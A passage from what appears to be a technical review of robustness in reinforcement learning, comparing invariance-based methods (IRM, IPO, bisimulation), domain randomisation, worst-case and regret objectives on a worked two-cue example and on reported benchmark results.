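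$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_d L_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}L_d(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

The constraint means that refitting the predictor to any single domain, with the representation fixed, would bring no improvement there.

In the two-feature problem, suppose a learner predicts the hidden cause $U$ from $X^1=k_dU+\text{noise}$, where $U$ and the noise are standard normal. The best prediction is $\frac{k_d}{k_d^2+1}X^1$, which is $0.5X^1$ in the domain with $k_d=1$ and $-0.5X^1$ in the domain with $k_d=-1$. No coefficient is best in both domains, so the representation has to drop $X^1$.

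It is hard to solve an optimisation problem whose constraint contains another optimisation problem, so in practice a penalty replaces the constraint. The usual version multiplies the model's output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of each domain's error with respect to $w$. A nonzero slope means rescaling the predictions would reduce the error in that domain. In the example, predicting $0.5X^1$ gives a slope of 0 in the first domain and 2 in the second, and the penalty pushes the coefficient towards zero.

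Even the exact constraint is weaker than invariance. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains that for yes-or-no predictions, the domains only have to agree on where the probability crosses one half, not on the probabilities themselves. Something similar happens in the example if the training domains have $k_d=0.5$ and $k_d=2$. The best coefficient is 0.4 in both, so $X^1$ satisfies the constraint. Yet $X^1$ reveals $U$ much more precisely in the second domain, and it misleads the learner wherever $k_d$ is negative.

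### Invariant Policy Optimization

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply the same principle to actions. They look for a representation and a policy $\pi$ on top of it that solve

$$\max_{\phi,\,\pi}\ \sum_d V(\pi\circ\phi,d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}V(\bar\pi\circ\phi,d)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

In the running example, a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the key's colour differs between domains. The domains may differ in any way that doesn't change which actions are best.

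The algorithm, IPO, treats the problem as a game with one policy per training domain:

1. Combine the policies by averaging their outputs. For a choice among a few actions, IPO averages the scores that the policies give each action and converts the result into probabilities. For motor commands, it averages the means and standard deviations.
2. Run the combined policy in the first domain, and adjust only that domain's policy so as to raise the return there. Sonar and colleagues use PPO for this step.
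3. Do the same for each of the other domains in turn, then start again.
4. Optionally, update the shared representation from time to time to raise the total return.

The agent uses the combined policy in new domains. In most of their experiments, Sonar and colleagues skip the fourth step and pass observations through unchanged, so the policies themselves must ignore irrelevant features.

The game is in equilibrium when no policy can raise the return in its own domain by changing alone. If each policy is flexible enough to offset all the others, it can make the average optimal in its own domain. The average must therefore be optimal in every training domain at equilibrium, which is the constraint above.

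In the prediction example with $k_d=\pm1$, the best average coefficient is 0.5 for one player and −0.5 for the other, so each player keeps moving its own coefficient to offset the other's. If coefficients must stay between −10 and 10, the players end up at 10 and −10, and their average is 0, the correct value. But if the training domains have $k_d=1$ and $k_d=0.5$, the players end up at 10 and −9.2. Their average is 0.4, the smaller of the two best coefficients, so the learner still relies on $X^1$.

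The link between equilibria and invariance comes from earlier work on prediction. Taking turns is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new domains to future work.

### Three experiments with IPO

The first experiment is a linear control problem with a state of 20 numbers. The agent observes a rotated form of these numbers, followed by up to 2,000 distractors, which are also linear functions of the state. The function that produces the distractors differs between domains, so a policy that relies on them fails in a new domain. The table gives the cost in new domains, where lower is better, with the standard deviation over ten seeds. An oracle that knows the state achieves 32.1.

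| Training domains, distractors | Pooled training | Pooled, two-layer policy | IPO | IPO, learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 domains, 1,000 | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 71.3 ± 2.1 |
| 5 domains, 1,000 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 53.9 ± 1.1 |
| 10 domains, 1,000 | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 45.3 ± 0.45 |
| 5 domains, 100 | 46.3 ± 2.4 | 36.3 ± 0.5 | 42.5 ± 2.0 | 38.5 ± 0.6 |
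| 5 domains, 2,000 | 94.7 ± 8.2 | 79.1 ± 3.4 | 59.4 ± 2.2 | 62.0 ± 1.6 |

With ten domains and 1,000 distractors, IPO outperformed both kinds of pooled training by several times the spread across seeds. But with only 100 distractors, pooled training of a two-layer policy did better than either version of IPO. The two-layer policy can express only what a linear policy can, though the second layer changes how training proceeds.

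In the coloured-key experiment, the agents trained with red and green keys and then had to use grey ones. Over ten seeds, IPO's average reward was 0.85 ± 0.03 and pooled PPO's was 0.80 ± 0.12. The difference of 0.05 is small compared with PPO's spread of 0.12. IPO's rewards also varied less, but a single failed PPO run could explain that, since nine runs at 0.84 and one at 0.44 would give about the same mean and spread.

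In the third experiment, a simulated robot with a hook for a hand learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1. At a friction of 1.5, there was no clear difference in success over five seeds, with IPO opening 81.0 ± 12.6 per cent of doors and PPO 78.2 ± 13.7 per cent. The methods differed more clearly in technique. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while PPO hooked it in one, pushed with the outside of the hook in three, and mixed the two in the last. Pushing works on loose hinges but less reliably on stiff ones.

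The invariance constraint cannot explain IPO's advantage in the first two experiments. A policy that ignores the distractors or key colour is optimal in every training domain, so any policy with the highest average return must also be optimal in each of them. Pooled training and IPO therefore have the same ideal solutions. With ten domains and 1,000 distractors, there are many such solutions, because acting optimally in all ten domains places 180 conditions on the 1,000 distractor weights for each motor command, which leaves 820 degrees of freedom. It would generally take 51 domains to force all these weights to zero. IPO's lead must come from which of the many solutions its training reaches.

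IPO's averaging of several policies and its lower learning rate, half that of pooled training in all three experiments, are two other features that could have this effect. Sonar and colleagues report no baseline that averages several policies trained on pooled data, so the effect of averaging remains unknown. Averaging may matter, since Ghosh and colleagues found that an ensemble without any penalty already beat plain PPO on new game levels.

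### Keeping only what predicts reward and dynamics

In a problem with many steps, a representation that predicts the next reward may leave out information the agent needs later. In cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but future rewards also depend on the velocities of the cart and pole. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for all the variables that influence the reward directly or through later states.

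Block MDPs are families of environments with the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards but different observations, as when a camera moves. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so a representation that recovers the state always exists, and it works in every domain.

Bisimulation is the criterion for what to keep. Two states are bisimilar if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. For a robot that washes dishes, two pictures of a kitchen that differ only in the wallpaper are bisimilar.

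When the variables are given and their relations are linear, Zhang and colleagues' method first finds the variables that predict the reward in the same way in every domain. It then looks for the variables that predict those, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. In a test with three variables, it discarded the irrelevant one, and its predictions stayed accurate when that variable took new values. An ordinary linear model that gave the irrelevant variable any weight could be wrong by any amount. Search time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for images Zhang and colleagues train networks instead. One encoder represents what the domains share, another represents what is specific to each, and the two are trained together to predict the next image. The shared encoder is also trained to predict rewards, with a penalty for output that reveals which domain an image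 came from.

They tested this on a simulated running robot with two background colours in training and two new ones in testing. The shared encoder gave more accurate predictions than pooled training, but it failed with only one training domain, because a single domain gives no evidence about which features are stable. With the invariant risk minimisation penalty, the error started much larger and fell very slowly, and they found the penalty "very brittle to tune". In a cart-pole task, they added scaled copies of the state to the observation, with factors of 1 and 2 in training and 3 in testing. With their method, the return dropped much less in the new domain than with pooled training or the penalty.

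A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no criterion with a distance:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|r(s_i,a)-r(s_j,a)\big|+c\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),P(\cdot\mid s_j,a)\big)\Big].$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, measured using $d$ itself, and $c$ is between 0 and 1. Two states are $1-c$ apart if their rewards differ by 1 now but their futures are identical, and 1 apart if their rewards differ by 1 forever.

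*Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) uses such a metric to handle changing camera angles. A simulator renders each state from two angles. Training makes the two representations of a state agree and the distance between representations of different states match the metric, whether or not the images come from the same angle. With angles of up to 45 degrees to either side, the method did better than two alternatives on all five walking, running and hopping tasks. It also did better on a walking task tested at 45 degrees after training on angles only up to about 34 degrees. However, the agent receives the camera angle as an input, so the experiments do not test whether it can handle an unknown angle.

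A larger test suggests that the metric itself contributes little. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five metric-learning methods with two simpler ones in 370 task settings with irrelevant noise or backgrounds. The simpler methods were SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which also learns to predict the reward and the next representation. Both remained competitive, including on backgrounds absent from training.

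Luo and colleagues also trained encoders separately from the agent to see what each training signal contributed. An encoder trained only on the metric filtered out some noise, but one trained to predict its own next representation did better, and adding the metric usually brought no further improvement. Layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of the network's features, often mattered more. On a noisy running task, it raised DeepMDP's return from 348 to 776, slightly above the 762 of the best metric method with the same normalisation. Prediction and normalisation may therefore account for much of the success that earlier papers credited to metrics. The study does not cover the comparison across labelled domains that Zhang and colleagues rely on.

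### Penalising changes in the representation

Designers sometimes know which changes are irrelevant. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent in a single version of the environment and use altered images only for a penalty:

$$\mathcal L_{RL}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{s,\,g}\big\|f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(g(s))\big\|^2.$$

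The first term is the usual training loss, $g$ is a random recolouring, and $f_\theta(s)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The penalty builds in the assumption that colour does not matter, which an agent trained with plain domain randomisation has to learn from its rewards.

They also bound the effect of colour on the return. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size and changing the colouring shifts the policy's action probabilities by at most $\kappa$ in total variation, the returns under any two colourings differ by at most $2r_{\max}\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this improves on the trivial limit only if $\kappa$ is below 0.01, so the bound is more useful for motivating the penalty than for predicting performance.

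In a cart-pole task with coloured backgrounds, an agent trained with domain randomisation learned more slowly than the penalised agent when the colours covered an eighth of the possible range, and reached a lower score when they covered half. The penalised agent learned equally well in both cases. In a car-racing game with backgrounds of any colour, agents trained with domain randomisation or a version of EPOpt failed to learn, while the penalised agents drove well on original and recoloured tracks. The cart-pole comparison used ten seeds and the car-racing comparison used five.

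The penalty is harmful if the altered feature matters. If the recolourings made oil look like dry floor, the penalty would teach a parcel robot to ignore oil. For the same reason, it is unsuitable for hidden friction or mass, where the agent has to notice differences and change its behaviour.

### Too few domains, or the wrong invariance

A designer who doesn't know which features are irrelevant has to infer them from the training domains. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), the common penalty for invariant risk minimisation does not reliably produce the intended invariance, and it overfits when training domains are limited. Cheng (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, cites an earlier analysis in which success depends on the number of domains and the dimension of the misleading features, with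 51 domains for 1,000 distractors as an example.

Another danger is enforcing a condition that does not fit the problem. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three conditions. If the features cause the target, the target should be independent of the domain once the features are known, which is what invariant risk minimisation aims for. If the target causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the features should be independent of the domain among cases with the same target. If a hidden cause affects both, the features should have the same distribution in every domain.

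This last condition resembles the penalty that stops an encoder from revealing the domain. Suppose 10 per cent of floors are oily in one building and 50 per cent in another. A representation that detects oil then gives evidence about which building the robot is in. A strong enough penalty will therefore remove the information about oil, although the robot needs it in both buildings.

Behnam and Wang tested the methods on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour matched the correct answer for 90 and 80 per cent of pictures in the two training domains, but for only 10 per cent in the test domain. A classifier that used only colour would therefore score 10 per cent in the test.

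Ordinary training scored 27.2 ± 11.3 per cent over five seeds, and invariant risk minimisation scored 21.3 ± 13.2. Behnam and Wang attribute the lower score to enforcing the wrong invariance for this task, in which the digit determines the colour. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap is well within the spread across seeds and a method that enforces the condition they consider correct scored only 10.3 ± 0.5, about what predicting from colour alone would give. Their own method, which chooses among the three conditions during training, reached 45.2 ± 10.0. This is a clear improvement but still below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing, and they chose the strength of its penalty using accuracy in the test domain.

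Invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training had nearly the same average accuracy on three collections of photographs and drawings: 62.2 and 62.2 per cent on the first, 74.5 and 74.3 on the second, and 56.1 and 56.5 on the third. On simulated data, Behnam and Wang's method outperformed ordinary training, but its lead shrank from 12.7 points to 7.0 as they made the training domains more alike.

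The problem is much easier for an agent that does not have to discover which features are unstable. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of PPO designed to ignore misleading features. In three variants of cart-pole, it closed between 99.8 and 100 per cent of the performance gap those features had caused. The result shows how much an agent can gain from knowing which features to ignore, but does not show that it can learn to identify them from data.

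### Correlations that the policy creates

An agent's own habits can create a misleading correlation, even in a single unchanging environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. It can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it no longer needs to, because its location reveals which signal it saw.

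Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and then added a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents often went to the wrong goal, although they could have remembered the signal. Both paths had been available in training, so the agents needed no new skill to handle the ice.

Comparing domains may not expose this error. If the agent takes the same two paths in every training domain, location predicts the correct goal in all of them and looks invariant. Extra domains help only if they change where the agent goes, as the ice would have if it had been present in training.

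Suau (2025) found in *Breaking Habits* that the advantage, a standard element of policy-gradient training, can reduce the problem. Policy-gradient algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to a weight, which can be either the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, or the advantage, which is $Q(s,a)$ minus the average value $V$. Both weights give the same update in expectation, but a real update uses a limited batch of experience that may lack rare situations.

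Suau's example is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. Opening the door with the key earns 1, and reaching it without the key earns nothing. Suppose the agent's representation $\Phi$ contains only its location. Then

$$A(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big),$$

where $P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is how often this state and action occur among all those with the same representation, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the others. The more common a case is, the less weight it gets.

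The table shows the weights for stepping towards the door from the last cell before it.

| Probability of choosing the best action | Agent has the key there | Weight with key, $Q$ | Weight with key, advantage | Weight without key, $Q$ | Weight without key, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% of visits | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

If the weight is $Q$, a batch that contains only visits with the key strongly reinforces going to the door from that cell, whether or not the agent has the key. If the weight is the advantage, the same batch has almost no effect, while a single visit without the key has a large effect.

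Suau compared the two weights in this corridor, the icy maze and a third small grid world, with ten seeds each. Both kinds of agent did well in training, but only those trained on advantages also did well when forced off their usual paths. The benefit disappeared in the corridor when Suau rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, as most PPO implementations do. This may be why the earlier PPO agents failed on the ice. Larger batches also helped agents trained on $Q$, except in the icy maze, where they made little difference. All three environments were designed to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

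## One decision problem under each objective

Most examples so far suited one objective better than the others, which makes the objectives hard to compare. The following problem is small enough to solve by hand under every objective.

### Two cues and a hidden cause

A hidden cause $U$ and a visible cue $X^2$ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A second visible cue $X^1$ equals $U$ with probability $q$ and $-U$ otherwise. The agent sees both cues, chooses $A=+1$ or $A=-1$, and earns

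$$A\,(0.5\,X^2+U).$$

Only $q$ differs between domains, so $q$ is the context.

If the agent follows $X^1$ (sets $A=X^1$), the part of the reward from $X^2$ averages zero because the two cues are independent. The part from $U$ is +1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise, so the expected reward is $q-(1-q)=2q-1$. If the agent follows $X^2$, it always gets 0.5 from the $X^2$ part and an average of zero from the $U$ part, so its expected reward is 0.5 in every domain.

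An agent that knew $q$ would follow $X^1$ when $q$ is above 0.75, do the opposite of $X^1$ when $q$ is below 0.25, and follow $X^2$ in between. It would earn the larger of 0.5 and $|2q-1|$.

### Training on q = 0.9 and q = 0.7

With these two training domains, following $X^1$ earns 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. This is the highest average any memoryless policy can reach, so the average objective selects this policy. If the agent is then deployed in a domain with $q=0.1$, it earns −0.8.

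For memoryless policies, the average objective depends on $q$ only through its mean. If domain randomisation draws $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, so training selects $X^2$ even if no one has identified the stable cue.

The worst-case objective selects $X^2$, whose lowest return is 0.5, over $X^1$, whose lowest return is 0.4. CVaR also selects $X^2$ whenever $\alpha$ is below two thirds. Minimax regret selects a mixture of the two. Following $X^1$ falls short of the best possible return by 0 in the first domain and 0.1 in the second, while following $X^2$ falls short by 0.3 and 0. The mixture that minimizes the larger shortfall follows $X^1$ in three quarters of the cases where the cues disagree, and falls short by 0.075 in both domains.

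Rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose $q$ separately for each observation and action, reverses the worst-case result. For an agent that follows $X^2$, a higher $q$ raises the reward when the cues agree and lowers it by the same amount when they disagree. These effects cancel if $q$ is the same in both cases. A rectangular adversary can use 0.7 when the cues agree and 0.9 when they disagree, which lowers the apparent worst case of $X^2$ to 0.3. The worst case of $X^1$ is still 0.4, so the agent follows $X^1$.

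| Policy | Selected by | $q=0.9$ | $q=0.8$ | $q=0.7$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $X^1$ | Average; rectangular worst case | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Follow $X^1$ in 3/4 of disagreements | Minimax regret | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.125 | −0.475 |
| Follow $X^2$ | Worst case; CVaR for $\alpha<2/3$; invariance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learn $q$ from rewards (long run) | Average with memory, if training covers every $q$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

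### Training domains that are too alike

If the training domains have $q=0.9$ and $q=0.8$, following $X^1$ earns at least 0.6 in both. The worst-case objective now also selects $X^1$, and the agent earns −0.8 at $q=0.1$. A worst case over two domains covers every mixture of them, here every $q$ between 0.8 and 0.9, but nothing outside that range. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) makes the same point about robust regression and gives it as a reason to look for invariance instead.

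The invariant policy follows $X^2$, whose effect on the reward is the same in every domain, so it also earns 0.5 at $q=0.1$. If $q=0.5$ is possible, $X^1$ can become useless and no memoryless policy has a better worst case, in line with the earlier theorem. But if $q$ stays between 0.8 and 0.9, the invariant policy gives up 0.1 to 0.3 in reward per decision.

A learner can discover that $X^1$ is unstable, because it can infer $U$ from the reward after each decision and measure how often $X^1$ matched it. To distinguish a $q$ of 0.9 from one of 0.8 at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, it needs about 200 records from each domain. To distinguish 0.9 from 0.7, it needs about 60. If $q$ is 0.9 in every training domain, the learner cannot discover the instability from any number of records, a limit that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) also notes for invariant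 risk minimisation.

The learner also has to compare rewards, not just best actions. For an agent that sees only $X^1$, following it is the best policy wherever $q$ is above 0.5. With either pair of training domains, $X^1$ therefore satisfies the constraint behind Invariant Policy Optimization, which requires one policy to be optimal in every training domain.

### What memory adds

An agent that makes many decisions in one domain and sees its rewards can learn $q$ without experimenting, because it can infer $U$ from each reward, whatever action it took. In the long run it earns the larger of 0.5 and $|2q-1|$ per decision. Learning can be quick. If $q$ is either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the best policy earns an average of 0.5 on the first decision, 0.64 on the second and 0.73 on the third, with later decisions approaching 0.8.

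If the agent doesn't see its rewards, memory is useless. The four combinations of $X^1$ and $X^2$ are equally likely in every domain, so the cues alone contain no information about $q$.

Even with rewards, the result depends on the training domains. An agent may update its beliefs correctly but consider only the values of $q$ it trained on. If those were 0.9 and 0.7 and the true value is 0.1, the frequent mismatches between $X^1$ and $U$ fit 0.7 better, so the agent settles on 0.7, follows $X^2$ and earns 0.5 per decision instead of the possible 0.8. If it trained on 0.9 and 0.8, it settles on 0.8, keeps following $X^1$ and earns −0.8.

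### What the objectives require and cost

The objectives differ in how much the designer must know about the contexts and their probabilities. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers worst-case optimisation too cautious because it ignores any knowledge of how likely each context is. In practice this knowledge is often limited, and He and Xu note that designers still choose randomisation ranges largely by trial and error.

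Domain randomisation and most deep worst-case methods need a simulator that can run in any context in the set. Some robust MDP methods need only the nominal model, which helps when a simulator for the whole set would be laborious to build, but they usually require additional assumptions, such as finitely many states and actions.

| Objective | Needed in advance | Shifts covered | Lost if nothing shifts | How it fails | Computing cost |
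|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, memoryless | Distribution over contexts | Contexts in the distribution, on average | Little if training centres on the real context | Rare or unsimulated contexts can go badly | Close to ordinary training |
| Average, with memory | The same, and observations that reveal the context | Contexts the agent can identify in time | The cost of identifying the context | Evidence comes too late or never | Higher, because the policy must process histories |
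| Worst case | Uncertainty set | Every context in the set | Often much, if the set is wide | Real context outside the set; impossible combinations inside it | Adds a search for the worst context; intractable for some sets |
| CVaR | Distribution and $\alpha$ | As for the average, with more weight on bad contexts | Between average and worst case | Few useful episodes when $\alpha$ is small | Simple versions discard most episodes |
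| Minimax regret | Set, and the best return in each context | Every context in the set, relative to what is achievable there | At most the largest regret | Wrong estimates of the best return | Often a second agent |
| Invariance | Varied, labelled domains or causal knowledge | Shifts of any size in the unstable features | Whatever the unstable features would have added | Domains too alike; no useful stable feature | Exact search doubles with each feature |

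The number of simulated steps is a poor measure of training time if many simulators can run at once. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared the learning algorithms PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO needed the most simulated experience, but with parallel simulators it often produced a good policy sooner than the other two. The researchers also trained the algorithms with five widths of randomisation. Wider ranges did not consistently give better results, even when they contained the test contexts, and no algorithm consistently benefited more from randomisation than the others.

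### Average against worst case on the same tasks

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, compared domain randomisation with their own worst-case method, M2TD3, on 19 simulated control tasks. M2TD3 trains a network to predict the return in each context. It uses the predictions to move several candidate contexts towards lower returns, and improves the policy against the worst candidate. Both methods produced memoryless policies and used the same underlying algorithm, TD3, with ten training runs per task. These are four of the results:

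| Task | Worst context, M2TD3 | Worst context, randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, varied pole mass | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Ant, varied torso and leg mass | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| HalfCheetah, varied friction | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Small Hopper | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

M2TD3, which optimises worst-case performance, had the better worst case in 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomisation, which optimises average performance, had the better average in 13. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation sometimes had the better worst case because worst-case training is less stable.

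Another experiment used an adversary that may choose a new context at every step, although the true context in these tasks stays fixed. This stronger adversary gave a lower worst-case return in 17 of the 19 tasks than a version of the paper's own method built on the same algorithm. This fits the earlier argument that guarding against impossible changes makes a policy too cautious.

In *RRLS*, a benchmark suite, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on five of these environments, varying three physical parameters in each. They scaled the scores so that ordinary training in a single environment gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. The table gives the averages over the five tasks, with the spread across ten seeds.

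| Training | Worst context | Average over contexts |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.0 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.68 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| M2TD3 | 1.0 ± 1.01 | 1.0 ± 0.59 |
| Learned adversary (RARL) | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Adversary that alters actions (NR-MDP) | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

The results follow the same pattern as in the earlier study, but their spread is so large that the worst-case ranking is uncertain. Domain randomisation's advantage in average performance is clearer. Training against altered actions did worse than no robust training by both measures, so training against one kind of disturbance can hurt performance when the real shift is of another kind. The robust methods also learned more slowly. On the walking task, RARL's performance settled only towards the end of five million steps.

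Worst-case results depend heavily on the algorithm, and M2TD3's scores understate what the worst-case objective can achieve. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) separates the search for the worst transition model from training, which becomes a series of ordinary RL problems with fixed dynamics. A variant that searched on a grid averaged 2.04 times M2TD3's normalised worst-case score, though the method performed poorly on the four-legged Ant.

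Focusing on hard contexts does not have to slow learning. *Fast and Robust* (2025) selects a diverse set of training contexts that it predicts will be difficult. On two control tasks with randomised contexts, it matched the best average return of ordinary domain randomisation with 2.4 and 1.3 times fewer training steps, and did better in the worst contexts.

None of these experiments includes an invariant policy. For tool-using language models, Zhou and colleagues compare only ordinary training, randomised training and a mixture of the two. The closest test of worst-case methods against invariant features comes from the second hybrid below, but that test leaves out domain randomisation.

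### Limiting the worst case to named shifts

A worst-case method protects against shifts of limited size, but often without regard to which of them are plausible. An invariant method protects against particular shifts, but assumes that they can be arbitrarily large. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, combine the two restrictions. An expert marks in a causal graph the variables $Z$ whose distribution may change, such as the age of a hospital's patients, and sets a limit $\delta$ on the size of the change. With $P$ for the training distribution and $V$ for all the other variables, the uncertainty set is

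$$\big\{\,Q:\ Q(z,v)=\nu(z)\,P(v\mid z),\quad D(\nu\,\|\,P_Z)\le\delta\,\big\}.$$

The adversary may replace the distribution of $Z$ with any $\nu$ within distance $\delta$ of the original, but it cannot change how $Z$ affects the variables downstream of it. The method, RISe, assumes that no hidden variable confounds the observed ones and that nothing in the graph causes $Z$.

Under this idea, the choice between the two cues depends on how far $X^1$ can deteriorate. If an expert is sure that $q$ will stay at 0.8 or above, the agent should follow $X^1$ and can count on 0.6. If $q$ might fall to 0.7, it should follow $X^2$. The invariant policy follows $X^2$ in both cases. RISe itself doesn't cover this problem, because $U$ is a hidden confounder.

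In one test, Singh and colleagues estimated how accurately a fixed policy would dose warfarin for a patient population with a different racial mix. RISe's estimate had a lower error than the estimate from a method that allowed all variables to shift. That method was so pessimistic that its squared error was about 0.7, compared with 0.1 from ignoring the shift.

For problems with many steps, RISe evaluates given policies but does not train new ones. It solves a rectangular robust Bellman equation in which only the marked part of the next state can shift. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, where discharge from intensive care earns 1 and death −1, standard evaluation gave a policy a value of −0.04. The worst-case value was −0.94 when the whole state could shift and −0.66 when only the glucose dynamics could. On a small grid with a cliff, where an accidental slip could become more likely, the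 standard estimate was −1,136, the unrestricted worst case was −1,448, and the restricted worst case was −1,416.

A smaller uncertainty set can never give a lower worst case, so only the size of these differences is informative, not their direction. Singh and colleagues do not compare either sequential estimate with the policy's true value after a shift, so the less pessimistic estimate is not necessarily more accurate. The guarantee does not hold if the expert forgets to mark a variable that shifts.

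### Robust state-confounded MDPs

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, start from a driving example. In training, traffic is heavy by day and light at night, because human activity, which the car does not observe, follows the time of day. A car that has learned to judge traffic by brightness may fail on a night with heavy traffic. In their model, a hidden variable $c_t$ influences several parts of the next state at once:

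$$s^i_{t+1}\sim\mathcal P^i_t(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,c_t),\qquad c_t\sim P^c_t.$$

A robust state-confounded MDP scores a policy by its worst return over all distributions of the hidden variable $c_t$ within distance $\sigma$ of the training distribution. The adversary can therefore remove the correlation between brightness and traffic, but only by changing the distribution of $c_t$. Unlike a context, $c_t$ takes a new value at every step, and it has no direct effect on the reward.

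Ding and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of $T\ge2$ steps and $\sigma$ above one half in total variation, there are problems in which the best policy for a standard robust MDP falls at least $T/8$ short of the best policy for their model, however large the standard uncertainty set is.

In a small example, an agent chooses once between two actions and then stays in the state it reaches. In training, the hidden variable is always 0, the first action leads to a reward of 1 per step, and the second leads to no reward. If the hidden variable is 1, the rewards are swapped. The adversary of a rectangular robust MDP can make the first action worse without making the second one better, so the agent has no reason to hedge and always takes the first action. If the hidden variable then becomes 1 with probability 0.75, the agent gets on average only a quarter of the possible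 later reward, while choosing by coin toss would get half on average, whatever the hidden variable's value.

Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates a change in the hidden variable without knowing what that variable is:

1. Take some of the recorded states and choose one component of each at random, such as brightness.
2. Replace its value with that of another record which differs as much as possible in this component and as little as possible in the others.
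3. Predict the next state and reward for the altered state with a learned model that uses as few causal links as possible.
4. Train an ordinary algorithm, SAC, on the original and altered records together.

The test used eight driving and robot-arm tasks with built-in misleading correlations. The table gives average scores over these tasks, where 1 is the score of ordinary SAC in the training conditions.

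| Method | Training conditions | After the correlation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Robust MDP, Gaussian noise on states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Robust MDP, uniform noise on states | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Adversary that alters observations (ATLA) | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Bisimulation features (DBC) | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Active sampling of uncertain transitions | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 |

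RSC-SAC kept most of its performance after the shift, while every other robust or invariant method did slightly worse than ordinary training. However, Ding and colleagues designed the tasks around the kind of shift their method imitates. Their robust MDP baselines only add noise to the states, so they do not show the best that worst-case training can do. The bisimulation method had already failed in training on several tasks, so we can infer little about invariance itself from its low score after the shift.

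In a driving task called Behavior, RSC-SAC scored 1.02, but only 0.66 without the altered components and 0.51 without the learned causal graph. The method worked well when it altered between 20 and 70 per cent of the data. Above 80 per cent, performance fell in both the training and the shifted conditions. RSC-SAC was no better than ordinary SAC at handling strong random noise. In a lifting task with noise of standard deviation 0.1, it scored 0.44 and ordinary SAC scored 0.46.

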